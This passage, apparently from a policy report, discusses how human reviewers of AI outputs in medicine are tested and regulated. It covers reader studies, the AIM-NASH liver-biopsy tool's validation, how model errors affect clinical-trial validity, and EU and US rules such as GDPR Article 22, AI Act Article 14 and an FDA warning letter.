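His objection then applies fully to any company that claims credit for a reviewer but has no such number. It also has some force against companies that have one, because the worth of the reply depends on the quality of the test. A company could test its best reviewers on easy errors for one quiet afternoon, and use the result to legitimise a check that hardly works on a night shift.

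### Testing the person and the model together

The FDA draft covers this in one sentence, which says that if the context of use involves a "human in the loop", the evaluation should consider the performance of "the human-AI team, rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". The draft doesn't explain how to measure this, so a company has to design the evaluation itself.

The usual method is a *reader study*, in which people judge the same cases with and without the model. Each reader can do both, some weeks apart so that they forget the images, or the company can randomly assign each reader to one condition. The first design needs fewer readers because each is compared with themselves. Half the readers in that design should start with the model and half without it, so that a general change between sessions doesn't look like an effect of the model.

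The test set has to contain enough of the model's errors. Real errors, like the 14 missed cancers in Nottingham, are best because they resemble those that reviewers will meet. But at an error rate of 2%, a company would have to check about 5,000 outputs against a reference standard to collect 100 errors. It can instead invent as many errors as it needs, as in the ChatGPT trial. Invented errors may be easier to notice than real ones, though, which would make the reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

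Tests of reviewers also need careful scoring. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents, counted automation bias only when a resident gave the same wrong answer as the AI. This separates following the AI from finding the case difficult. The study also scored the BI-RADS category and the recommended treatment plan separately, so a wrong category that wouldn't affect the patient didn't count as a wrong plan.

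Above all, a company should measure how many wrong outputs reviewers correct separately from how many correct outputs they overturn, because a single accuracy figure can be badly misleading. Suppose a test set has 100 wrong outputs and 400 correct ones, and reviewers correct 60 of the wrong outputs and overturn eight of the correct ones. The company then uses the same reviewers in a hospital where the model is wrong in 2% of cases.

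| | Test set of 500 cases | 10,000 cases in routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 (20%) | 200 (2%) |
| Wrong outputs left uncorrected | 40 | 80 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 8 | 196 |
| Wrong after review | 48 (9.6%) | 276 (2.8%) |

In the test, the reviewers cut the error rate from 20% to 9.6%. If they caught mistakes and wrongly changed correct outputs at the same rates in the hospital, they would raise errors by more than a third, because correct outputs are much more common there. A company that reported only the test result would make a harmful check look excellent.

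The test can't prove that review does harm, either, because it isn't precise enough. With eight out of 400 correct outputs overturned, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 4%, and at 1%, review would slightly lower the hospital's error rate, to about 1.8%. Correct outputs are easy to collect, so the company should include many more of them. It also needs enough reviewers. Ten people who each judge the same 14 cases make 140 judgements, but one very hard case or one careless reviewer can make many of them wrong. The interval should therefore allow for variation among reviewers as well as cases, which will make it wider than if all 140 judgements were treated as independent.

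Even these rates may not hold in daily work, since reviewers who see an error in every fifth case soon learn to be suspicious. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied a similar problem in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They had radiologists read mammograms from a Swedish hospital's screening programme, with and without AI, in a sample where half the cases had cancer. They also had radiologists' original assessments of the same images from routine screening, where cancer was rare.

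A company can avoid the problem by planting known errors in ordinary work, much as airport security systems project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If a department handles 200 outputs a day and one in 50 is a planted error, its reviewers will see 100 planted errors in 25 working days. The software must recognise the planted cases and stop them from affecting any patient, whatever the reviewer does. Staff should know that errors are planted, but not when. Planting errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because errors become less rare. If so, the company has to keep planting them, because it has measured the performance of reviewers who expect to be tested.

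### What Annex 22 asks of the operator

The PIC/S draft treats the human operator as part of the process that needs evidence. Two relevant clauses apply when the model gives input to a decision made by a human operator and the company has reduced its testing of the model.

Clause 3.3 then requires the description of the model's intended use to include the operator's responsibility. The company must also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model, the operator may have to review or test every output, following a written procedure.

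In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari calls this a trade. He considers the operator's side harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Many factories already qualify the people who inspect vials by eye with sets that contain known defects, and retest them at intervals. The equivalent test for someone who reviews a model's verdicts would use a set that contains known wrong verdicts, with the model's output on the screen. Testing the reviewer on the vials without that output would repeat the mistake of using the 71% from the Nottingham study where the 39% belongs.

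The draft doesn't say how much testing must be reduced before it counts as diminished, and a company that claims to have tested its model fully might escape both clauses while still relying on a reviewer in practice. "Consistent performance" is also an imperfect target, because an operator who approves every output is perfectly consistent. The company would need to record what happened to wrong outputs, and in ordinary work nobody knows which outputs were wrong unless the company planted them or checked a sample independently.

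The draft at least links the amount of review to the amount of testing. The FDA's April 2026 warning letter, discussed in National Law Review, specifies who must review AI outputs, but not how to show that the review works. The drafters seem to recognise this gap for the generative models that Annex 22 may now allow. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions for their summer 2026 workshop, including what human oversight such models would still need once they have technical guardrails, and whether that oversight is sufficient to ensure accuracy.

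The company described earlier wants a final error rate of at most 0.8%. If a reviewer corrects 60% of the model's errors and never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, the model's test needs about 1,460 fewer cases.

But the company now has to show that the reviewers correct 60% of the model's errors. If their true rate is 70%, a test with a 90% chance of confirming that they exceed 60% needs about 195 known model errors, before allowing for differences among reviewers. A model that is wrong 2% of the time makes that many errors in about 9,750 cases. Planting errors would cost far less but make the test less realistic. The company would also need a separate test of how often the reviewers overturn correct outputs, and would have to repeat both tests when staff change or reviewers' skills fade.

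So having a reviewer doesn't remove the need for the missing validation. Part of it now has to be done on the reviewer instead of the model, and reviewers are harder to test because they tire, learn and eventually leave. A company that doesn't test its reviewers has tested neither them nor the model well enough to know how often a wrong output will take effect.

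## AI that measures results or selects patients in clinical trials

When a mistake by the Drug A model sends a participant home, that participant bears the risk. A model that scores a trial's biopsies can be wrong about hundreds of participants without harming any of them, if their treatment doesn't depend on the score. The harm comes later, if the errors lead regulators to approve a drug that does nothing or a company to abandon one that works. *Study validity*, the extent to which a trial gives a trustworthy answer to its question, therefore matters to many patients who never took part.

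How much a model's errors damage a trial's validity depends largely on whether they are of the same kinds and equally common in each *arm*. In the simplest design, one arm takes the drug and the other takes a placebo, an inactive treatment.

### Errors that hide an effect and errors that create one

Suppose 30% of patients on a drug truly improve, against 15% on placebo. A model decides who has improved, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both arms. The rate it reports is:

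reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For the drug this gives 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 34%. For placebo it gives 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 22%. Both rates are too high, and the difference between them has shrunk from 15 points to 12. When error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.8.

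With perfect measurement, the trial would need about 118 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect, using the usual two-sided 5% test. With this model, it needs about 216 per arm. If the company recruits only 118 per arm, the chance of detecting the drug's effect falls to about 54%.

If a model has the same error rates in both arms, its errors don't create an effect where there is none. For example, if the drug does nothing and 15% of patients improve in each arm, the model classifies about 22% as improved in both, and the trial is no more likely to produce a false positive than with perfect measurement.

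A useless drug can appear to work if the model's error rates differ between the trial arms. If the drug changes the look of the tissue in a way the model misclassifies as recovery, the model's specificity might fall to 80% on the drug but stay at 90% on placebo. The model would then classify 30.5% of patients on the drug as recovered, against 22% on placebo. With 216 patients per arm, the trial would have about a 52% chance of showing a significant benefit, when that chance should be 2.5%. Recruiting more patients increases the chance of a false success, to about 99% with 1,000 per arm.

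*Blinding* means hiding the treatment from whoever judges the result. When a model judges it, the company has to remove the treatment label from the model's input, along with anything that could reveal the treatment, such as a file name or a visit schedule that differs between arms. The staff who set the threshold or discard poor images must not know which treatment each patient received either. These steps stop people from favouring the drug, knowingly or not, and stop the model from using the label.

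However, blinding can't remove the drug's effects from the tissue. The model in the example didn't need data on who took the drug to make its error. To detect this kind of error, the company has to compare the model with a reference standard separately in each arm. Finding a drop in specificity from 90% to 80% would take about 200 patients per arm who truly had not improved, so the check could need as many patients as the trial.

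### Liver biopsies that experts score differently

The best-documented case of AI in this role concerns MASH, a severe fatty liver disease, formerly called NASH, that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. Trials of MASH drugs rely on biopsies, which are small samples of liver tissue. A pathologist scores each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells, 0 to 2) and fibrosis (scarring, 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis). Trials use these scores to help select patients, often those at fibrosis stage 2 or 3, and later to judge who has improved. An improvement of one fibrosis stage can count as success.

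Experts often disagree about these scores. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), a developer's answers to questions from the European Medicines Agency, describes a 2022 study by Brunt and colleagues in which specialists marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide but agreed unanimously on just one of them.

PathAI also points to a bias at enrolment, where borderline biopsies tend to receive scores that qualify the patient for the trial. If the follow-up biopsy then gets an unbiased score, the patient may seem to have improved even though the liver hasn't changed. This would happen in both arms, as with the false positives in the first example.

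Trials often deal with disagreement by having two pathologists read every biopsy and a third settle their differences. PathAI's tool, AIM-NASH, is meant to replace that panel with software and one pathologist. It marks the relevant features on a scanned slide and proposes all four scores. The company submitted its evidence in 2023, in PathAI's *EMA Novel Methodology Qualification Briefing Document* (2023), and the agency adopted a favourable opinion in February 2025. EMA called it the first such opinion on a method based on AI. (PathAI (2025) has since renamed the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist, and PathAI says it is not for diagnosing patients.)

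### The agreed use, and the one-point rule

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) defines the tool's context of use as aiding "a single central pathologist" in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both for enrolling patients and for measuring primary or secondary outcomes. The pathologist confirms that the sample is usable, looks for additional findings, and accepts or rejects each of the tool's four scores. The opinion covers slides from only one scanner model.

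A pathologist must check the tool's score, but the workflow limits what she can change. If her own score is within one point of the tool's, she accepts the tool's score. If the scores differ by two points or more, she rejects the tool's score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

A one-point difference in score can decide whether a patient enters a trial or counts as improved. EMA reports one-point disagreements with the tool in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in only 0.27% to 1.83%. The pathologist examines every biopsy, but the software's score is final in most disagreements.

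Without the rule, every pathologist could adjust every score, and the variation that the tool is meant to remove would return. EMA accepts the rule as a way to reduce individual bias and inconsistency. The rule also makes the scores more accurate if the tool is right more often than the pathologist when they differ by one point, and the validation studies suggest that this varies by feature.

### What the validation studies found

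PathAI measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, which gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between scores ÷ average distance expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the main study, pathologists using the tool assigned final fibrosis stages that differed from the expert panel's by 0.37 stages on average. Chance alone would have given an average difference of 1.07 stages, so kappa was 1 − 0.37/1.07, or about 0.65.

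The first large study tested the software without a pathologist on 607 samples from three drug trials. The software matched or beat individual pathologists on inflammation, ballooning and fibrosis. It did slightly worse on fat, but within the margin of 0.1 that PathAI had set in advance. It was also much more consistent than pathologists, pairs of whom agreed on 45% to 70% of scores. When a laboratory scanned the same slide on three different days, the software gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time. When three laboratories scanned the same slide, its scores agreed 85% to 91% of the time, and only ballooning clearly exceeded the 85% target.

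The main study tested the full workflow on 1,501 cases from three trials. Six pathologists used the tool, eight others read slides without it, and two expert panels supplied the reference standard. PathAI also tested the software alone on the same cases.

| Agreement with the expert panel (weighted kappa) | Pathologist without the tool | Tool alone | Pathologist with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
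| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The tool clearly improved scoring of inflammation and ballooning, the two features that pathologists find hardest, and made little difference to the others. For these two features, the one-point rule probably improves accuracy, because the tool's scores are closer to the panel's than the average pathologist's are.

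For early fibrosis, however, pathologists agreed with the panel less often when they used the tool. EMA asked for results at each stage, and PathAI supplied them in January 2024 in its second *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*. Of 170 biopsies that the panel placed at stage 1, pathologists using the tool agreed with the panel on 59, or 35%, compared with 60% for pathologists working without it. At this stage, the rule may prevent pathologists from correcting a real weakness in the tool. The training data contained few biopsies with mild fibrosis, which may partly explain the weakness.

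EMA also questioned whether individual pathologists were the right comparison, since the tool would replace a panel. PathAI responded by combining the scores of three unassisted pathologists and comparing the result with the expert panel. For fibrosis, the combined scores reached 0.719, compared with 0.655 for a single pathologist using the tool. For fat, the figures were 0.743 and 0.676. The pathologist using the tool did slightly better on ballooning and slightly worse on inflammation. All the differences were within the 0.1 margin, which EMA found reassuring. A trial that replaces its panel with the tool may still lose a little accuracy on fibrosis in return for consistency.

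When several pathologists used the tool on the same slides in the full workflow, their weighted kappas with one another ranged from 0.906 to 1. But the rule produces much of that agreement, because if the tool assigns stage 2, two pathologists who would have chosen stages 1 and 3 must both accept it.

### What the pathologist adds

The last two columns of the table are almost identical. EMA noticed the same pattern in PathAI's data and wrote that "the usefulness of the manual supervision should also be justified on data".

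PathAI answered with reasons instead of new data. It said a future trial might involve a drug that works in a new way, different entry criteria or another staining method, and a pathologist could catch the algorithm's resulting failures. The pathologist also has to judge whether the sample is adequate, confirm the diagnosis and look for other diseases, none of which the algorithm is trained to do. PathAI also argued for keeping the limits on how a pathologist can change a score.

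These reasons are sensible, but they concern the sample and the diagnosis much more than the scores. The study also couldn't have shown much benefit from correcting scores. In the fibrosis results, 497 of 1,429 final stages still differed from the panel's, 465 of them by exactly one stage. A pathologist who recognised one of these one-stage errors would normally have had to leave it in place.

EMA nevertheless relied on the pathologist when it assessed gaps in the model's development. PathAI had listed several, including unfamiliar artefacts, tissue from other organs and slides with very little usable tissue. EMA considered these gaps less important because a qualified pathologist always takes part, so human review again replaced some model testing. This seems reasonable for tissue from the wrong organ, which a liver pathologist should recognise, though the figures above don't measure how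 often pathologists do.

The FDA reached a similar decision on 8 December 2025, when it qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. The FDA (2025) based this on studies in which pathologists using the tool agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. It says that pathologists review the whole slide and the tool's output before accepting or rejecting the scores, and are "fully responsible for final interpretation". Under the workflow that EMA reviewed, pathologists would be responsible even for scores one point higher or lower than they would have given themselves.

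### Old trials with new scores

PathAI and its partners also used the tool to rescore biopsies from finished trials, this time without a pathologist. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, rescoring changed the size of the measured effect but not the conclusion.

| Patients whose disease activity score fell by at least 2 points | Resmetirom | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pathologist | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
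| Second pathologist | 42% | 19% | 23 points |
| AIM-NASH alone | 41% | 19% | 22 points |

The two human readers differed from each other by more than the second reader differed from the software. In the phase 3 trial of the same drug, the software again measured somewhat lower response rates in both arms, and the drug still succeeded. The lower rates could mean that the software made fewer false positive errors than the pathologists, or that it missed real improvements.

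In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, the software's scores showed a statistically significant benefit, while the pathologist's did not. The software may have removed random error and revealed a real effect, as in the first example of this section. Or the drug may have altered the tissue in a way that caused the software to score it incorrectly, as in the second. The two sets of scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

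EMA was reassured that rescoring made some effects larger and others smaller, and saw no sign of systematic bias. This is evidence against a general tendency to favour drugs over placebo, but it is weaker evidence about any particular drug, since the software could overstate one drug's effect and understate another's.

PathAI's second response also included a check on whether patients' fibrosis had improved between two biopsies. The expert panel found improvement in 21.2% of patients and pathologists using the tool found it in 24.4%, but the two methods agreed on only 77.7% of individual patients. These figures imply that pathologists using the tool found improvement in about 55% of the patients the panel considered improved, and no improvement in about 84% of the others.

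If those were the true sensitivity and specificity, the 15-point effect in the first example would shrink to about 6 points, and the trial would need roughly 850 patients per arm. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the disagreements must be the panel's mistakes. Pathologists without the tool did about as well, with average agreement of 79.2%. Measuring a change is hard with or without the tool, because an error in either biopsy can make the comparison wrong.

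This check can't rule out errors that differ between the drug and placebo arms. PathAI didn't know which patients had taken the drug, so the figures combine both arms. A tool that reported too many improvements on the drug and too few on placebo could produce the same total.

### What it would take to drop the pathologist

EMA says the tool can supplement a pathologist's review but not replace it. EMA doesn't specify in the opinion what evidence would allow the tool to replace that review, so any list of requirements has to be inferred from the gaps that EMA and PathAI acknowledge.

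The most basic gap concerns unusable samples. PathAI says that AIM-NASH always returns a score if tissue is present, although it failed to score seven blurred slides in the main study. In an earlier test of 250 cases, expert readers judged that 19 slides with one stain and 29 with the other could not be evaluated. Without a pathologist, the software would have to detect such slides itself. To show that it accepts at most 1% of unusable slides, it would have to reject about 300 of them without missing any, by the rule of three.

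The software would also need a way to detect other liver diseases, or the trial would need another step to do so. Its accuracy at fibrosis stage 1 would have to improve, or trials would have to avoid decisions that depend on it. For each drug with a new mechanism, someone would have to compare the software with an expert panel separately in the drug and placebo arms. EMA already advises developers to check, for the slides that pathologists rejected, whether the drug's effect looks different under the software's scores and human scores. That comparison would cover very few patients because rejections are rare.

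A smaller step would be to have the pathologist still check samples and diagnoses but not change the software's scores. Given the one-point rule, this would affect fewer than 2% of fibrosis stages. It would still be a new context of use, and the case for it would be weakest for a drug unlike any the software has been used with.

The present opinion covers only the current, locked version of the software. Companies that use the software must document later changes to it when they apply to market a drug, and major changes may require a new qualification.

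### Deciding which hospital admissions count

Many trials count events, such as hospital admissions for heart failure. Doctors at different hospitals may apply the term differently, so a committee often reads the records of each possible event and decides whether it meets the trial's definition. This is called *adjudication*, and a language model could do some or all of it.

The two kinds of error have different consequences here. If a trial has 2,000 patients per arm, and 200 on placebo and 150 on the drug have one heart-failure admission each, the drug has reduced admissions by 25%.

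| What the model does | Placebo | Drug | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| Misses 10% of events in both arms | 180 | 135 | 25% |
| Adds 50 unrelated admissions to each arm | 250 | 200 | 20% |

Missed events leave the estimated reduction unchanged but give the trial less evidence. False events make the drug look less effective. A model that adjudicates alone therefore needs very high specificity. One that only chooses which records the committee reads needs very high sensitivity instead, as does the software that clears normal chest X-rays.

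Error rates that differ between trial arms can again create a false treatment effect. Suppose a drug lowers a blood marker that doctors use to recognise heart failure but doesn't prevent any heart failure admissions, so each arm has 200. A model that relies on the marker might miss 10% of admissions on placebo and 30% on the drug. It would then count 180 on placebo and 140 on the drug, a false reduction of 22%. Hiding the treatment from the model wouldn't help, since the marker is in the records.

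Overall accuracy could easily hide this. If the patients had 4,000 admissions, the model would have missed 80 and classified the other 3,920 correctly, for 98% accuracy. To find the problem, the committee would have to read a random sample of the admissions the model had ruled out, and someone with access to the treatment codes would have to compare the trial arms.

### Patients who never hear about the trial

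Models can also help decide who enters a trial. Errors at this stage affect who takes part, and so whether the result applies to the patients who will eventually use the drug. They usually don't favour either arm, because the trial assigns treatments at random after selection.

The AIM-NASH fibrosis results show how easily such errors can go unnoticed. If the 1,429 biopsies were used to select patients at stage 2 or 3, the expert panel would accept 943 and pathologists using the tool would accept 944. PathAI cited these totals to show that the tool identifies about the same number of eligible biopsies, which is correct, but only 804 biopsies are on both lists. The tool-assisted list leaves out 139 that the panel would accept and includes 140 that the panel would reject, 62 of them with cirrhosis.

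According to EMA's figures, pathologists using the tool exclude fewer eligible biopsies than those working without it (about 15%, compared with 24%), but they accept more ineligible ones (about 29%, compared with 20%).

When a trial wrongly includes a patient, the mistake may be discovered later, as the patient meets the trial's doctors, has blood tests and returns for a second biopsy. A patient whom the trial wrongly turns away has no later visits that could reveal the mistake. PathAI's analysis of fibrosis improvement had to leave out people whom the original trials turned away but the tool would have admitted, because nobody had treated them or taken a second biopsy.

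Those patients had a biopsy that somebody could re-examine, but when a model searches hospital records for possible participants, the people it rejects may never learn that the trial exists.

If a hospital has 10,000 records, 500 of them from eligible patients, a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity lists 925 people, of whom 450 are eligible. Staff who check the list remove the 475 ineligible people, so the wrong inclusions take some time but do little harm. The records of the other 50 eligible patients are among the 9,075 that the model rejects and nobody opens. If staff re-read a random 200 of those, there is about a one in three chance that they find none of the 50.

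It also matters which 50 patients the model misses. If 40 of them come from a clinic with 100 eligible patients, perhaps because its doctors write notes in a format the model handles badly, that clinic loses 40% of its candidates while the overall sensitivity is still 90%. The trial could then provide little evidence about the kind of patient the clinic treats, and the 40 missed patients would lose the chance of an experimental treatment.

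A better test starts with records that the model hasn't sorted. Staff could screen 2,000 random records in full, which would yield about 100 eligible patients, and count how many of them the model finds. If it finds 90, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%. Only about 20 of the eligible patients would come from the clinic with the unusual notes, so the hospital would have to screen extra records from there to measure the problem precisely.

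## Rules that require a human decision whatever the model's accuracy

A hospital can estimate how many eligible patients its model misses by screening enough records, but that doesn't establish whether the law allows the model to turn patients away without human review. Some of the relevant laws would apply in the same way to a poor model and to one that never made a mistake.

Whether the law requires a human decision is a separate question from whether the model is accurate. A company that confuses the two might pay for a test of 2,430 cases and only then learn that the law requires a person to decide anyway. It might also treat a legally required signature as evidence that the outputs are right.

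### Why require a person at all

One reason these rules require a human decision is that somebody has to answer for the result. Unlike a person, a model can't lose a licence, pay damages or testify at an inquest. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that people working under good manufacturing practice (GMP) in medicine factories can share the work with a model but must sign for it themselves.

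A person can be accountable for a result without examining it. EU law has long required a named expert, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch of medicine before sale, and that person may be accountable for 10,000 vials without looking at each one. Someone could similarly take responsibility for a model after studying its test results and monitoring plan. The need for accountability justifies human review of every case only where nobody could fairly be held accountable for a decision without seeing the case, as with a doctor's judgement about one patient.

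People should also be able to contest a decision that harms them, which requires a person who will listen and can change it. That person can step in afterwards if the decision is reversible. A bank can refuse a loan today and grant it next week, but a Drug A participant who has the reaction at home can't go back and spend the night in hospital. People tend to contest only bad news. A patient who hears that her X-ray is normal has no reason to complain, even though a missed abnormality is the error most likely to harm her.

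Another reason to require a human decision is that a model can fail in ways its testers didn't foresee, as when a child's X-ray is sent to software meant for adults. This reason concerns the part of accuracy that testing can't reach, so it should weaken as experience with a model accumulates. A rule that rests on it alone should be open to relaxation, and Utah has already waived some of its prescribing rules for an AI system.

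Critics object that requiring a signature may add delay and blame without improving safety. Suppose software reports 20,000 chest X-rays a year as normal and is wrong about 20 of them. If a radiologist must approve every report and spends 90 seconds on each, the approvals take 500 hours. If she caught 39% of the errors, the share of AI-missed cancers that the Nottingham readers found, she would correct about eight, which is more than 60 hours of work for each correction. Finding a tumour may justify that time. But if she approves by habit and corrects none, her review only delays the reports and puts her name on the wrong ones.

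Requiring a signature could make people more careful before they sign. A radiologist who expects to take the blame may refuse to sign anything until she has seen a proper test of the software. This argument holds if she can really refuse, but it supports requiring a signature on the system more strongly than requiring one on every report.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

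An organisation may still use such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a hospital can't rely on a contract alone to let a model decide about its patients. These rules don't apply to the vials of Drug B, because a picture of a vial isn't personal data.

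*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), made it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process so that the decision isn't "solely" automated. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

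A lender had refused a loan to the applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. When Hesse's data-protection commissioner declined to act, she went to court.

According to National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision, by choosing independently what to do with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

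The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on whoever has the information. It didn't ban credit scoring, and the court left the German judges to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

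The case was about loans, so applying it to medicine is an inference. Suppose an outside vendor supplies the risk ratings for Drug A, and the investigator approves all 120 discharges from a screen that shows nothing else. By the court's reasoning, the vendor's rating would probably count as the decision, whatever the protocol says about the investigator's role. The liver-biopsy tool is harder to classify. A pathologist examines every slide, so the process isn't solely automated in the ordinary sense, but under the one-point rule the tool's score usually stands even when she disagrees.

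The court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and counting how often reviewers agree with the model wouldn't provide one, since even a perfect reviewer rarely disagrees with an accurate model. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers under Article 22 would do better to show what they examine and how they perform on the model's known errors.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but for most systems the Act doesn't require a person to check each case. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. How far these measures go depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

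A hospital might meet that standard by giving clinicians an hour to object to a report, or perhaps even by auditing the software regularly and having a way to switch it off. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

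A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Its staff might have effective means of overriding a model but not use them for a particular patient, whose case the model would then decide alone.

The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the latest start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Annex III includes emergency triage of patients, while AI in medical devices, such as software that reads X-rays, generally comes under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I.

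### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, the possibility of human review can take software out of device regulation altogether. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions isn't a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before sale. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
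- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

A program that suggests an antibiotic might show the lab result, the patient's allergies and the guideline it followed. A doctor can check each of these and disagree with the suggestion. If the program showed only "infection risk 0.83", without showing where the number came from, it would fail the last condition. Chest X-ray software fails the first condition, even if its output is clearly explained.

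The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer more than one option. In January 2026 it revised its guidance, and it now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when there is only one good treatment, since adding bad options wouldn't help. But a doctor can accept a single recommendation without having to choose, so it now matters more whether she looks at the basis for it.

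Article 22 restricts a model because nobody checks its decisions, whereas the American exemption frees software from regulatory review if the developer makes it possible for doctors to check its recommendations. The developer doesn't have to show that doctors do check them or that they catch mistakes. The Nottingham readers could see the whole mammogram and still overlooked most of the cancers that the AI had missed. The case for the exemption seems weakest in an emergency, when doctors may not have time to review even a well-explained recommendation.

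### What the FDA told Purolea

A more direct rule applies to American drug factories. In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan firm that made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. The resulting warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, includes a subsection on inappropriate use of AI.

The firm had told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used the agents to help create product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each batch. The agency said that the firm had to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules. The firm's failure to review them violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving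 or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

The regulation is decades older than these AI agents and applies equally to a draft written by a consultant. The FDA didn't identify a mistake in any of the AI-written documents. The missing review was a violation by itself, so proof that every page was correct would not have been a defence.

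The agency did give one example of overreliance. The regulation 21 CFR 211.100 requires process validation, evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it is meant to, but Purolea had distributed its products without it. When the inspectors pointed this out, the firm said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

A reviewer can find a wrong number on a page, but to notice a missing requirement she has to know the rules independently. If the only person in the quality unit had learned the rules from the same agent, her signature would have met the FDA's demand without adding any knowledge beyond what the agent had taught her. In its advice on AI-generated evidence, Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) describes the legal backstop as review by a qualified person who can independently assess accuracy and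 completeness.

The letter requires a person to clear AI output when a firm uses AI to help with manufacturing compliance, "such as development of procedures and specifications". That wording suggests the requirement covers paperwork and not inspection software like Drug B's, although "such as" could include other uses. The letter is also addressed to a single firm with unusually poor practices. Inspectors saw insects and filth, and the firm released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing batch records. A careful manufacturer can't infer much from the letter about how the FDA would treat a well-tested inspection camera.

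### Why the draft Annex 22 shuts out generative models

The PIC/S draft for medicine factories excludes some kinds of model from critical uses, even with a human reviewer. It defines critical uses as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models for these uses must be fixed and deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, so the draft excludes generative AI and large language models. Companies may use them in non-critical work, with qualified staff responsible for making sure that each output is suitable.

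The draft does not explain this criterion at length, but one likely reason for it is that random variation makes faults hard to trace. If a deterministic model misjudges a complaint about a medicine, an investigator can reproduce the mistake by running the complaint through the model again. Suppose instead that a model varies randomly and misjudges the complaint on one run in 20. An investigator who reruns it once has a 95% chance of getting the right answer. She would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95.

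But randomness doesn't prevent a company from measuring how often a model is wrong. If the model had that one-in-20 fault on each of 1,000 test cases, running each case once would produce about 50 errors. Drapeau points out that drug companies already validate biological assays whose results vary from run to run. A user can also remove most of the randomness by making a language model always choose its most probable next word. That would largely remove the draft's reason for excluding the model, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

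He thinks the larger problem is that several of the draft's controls depend on things that an outside vendor's language model may not provide.

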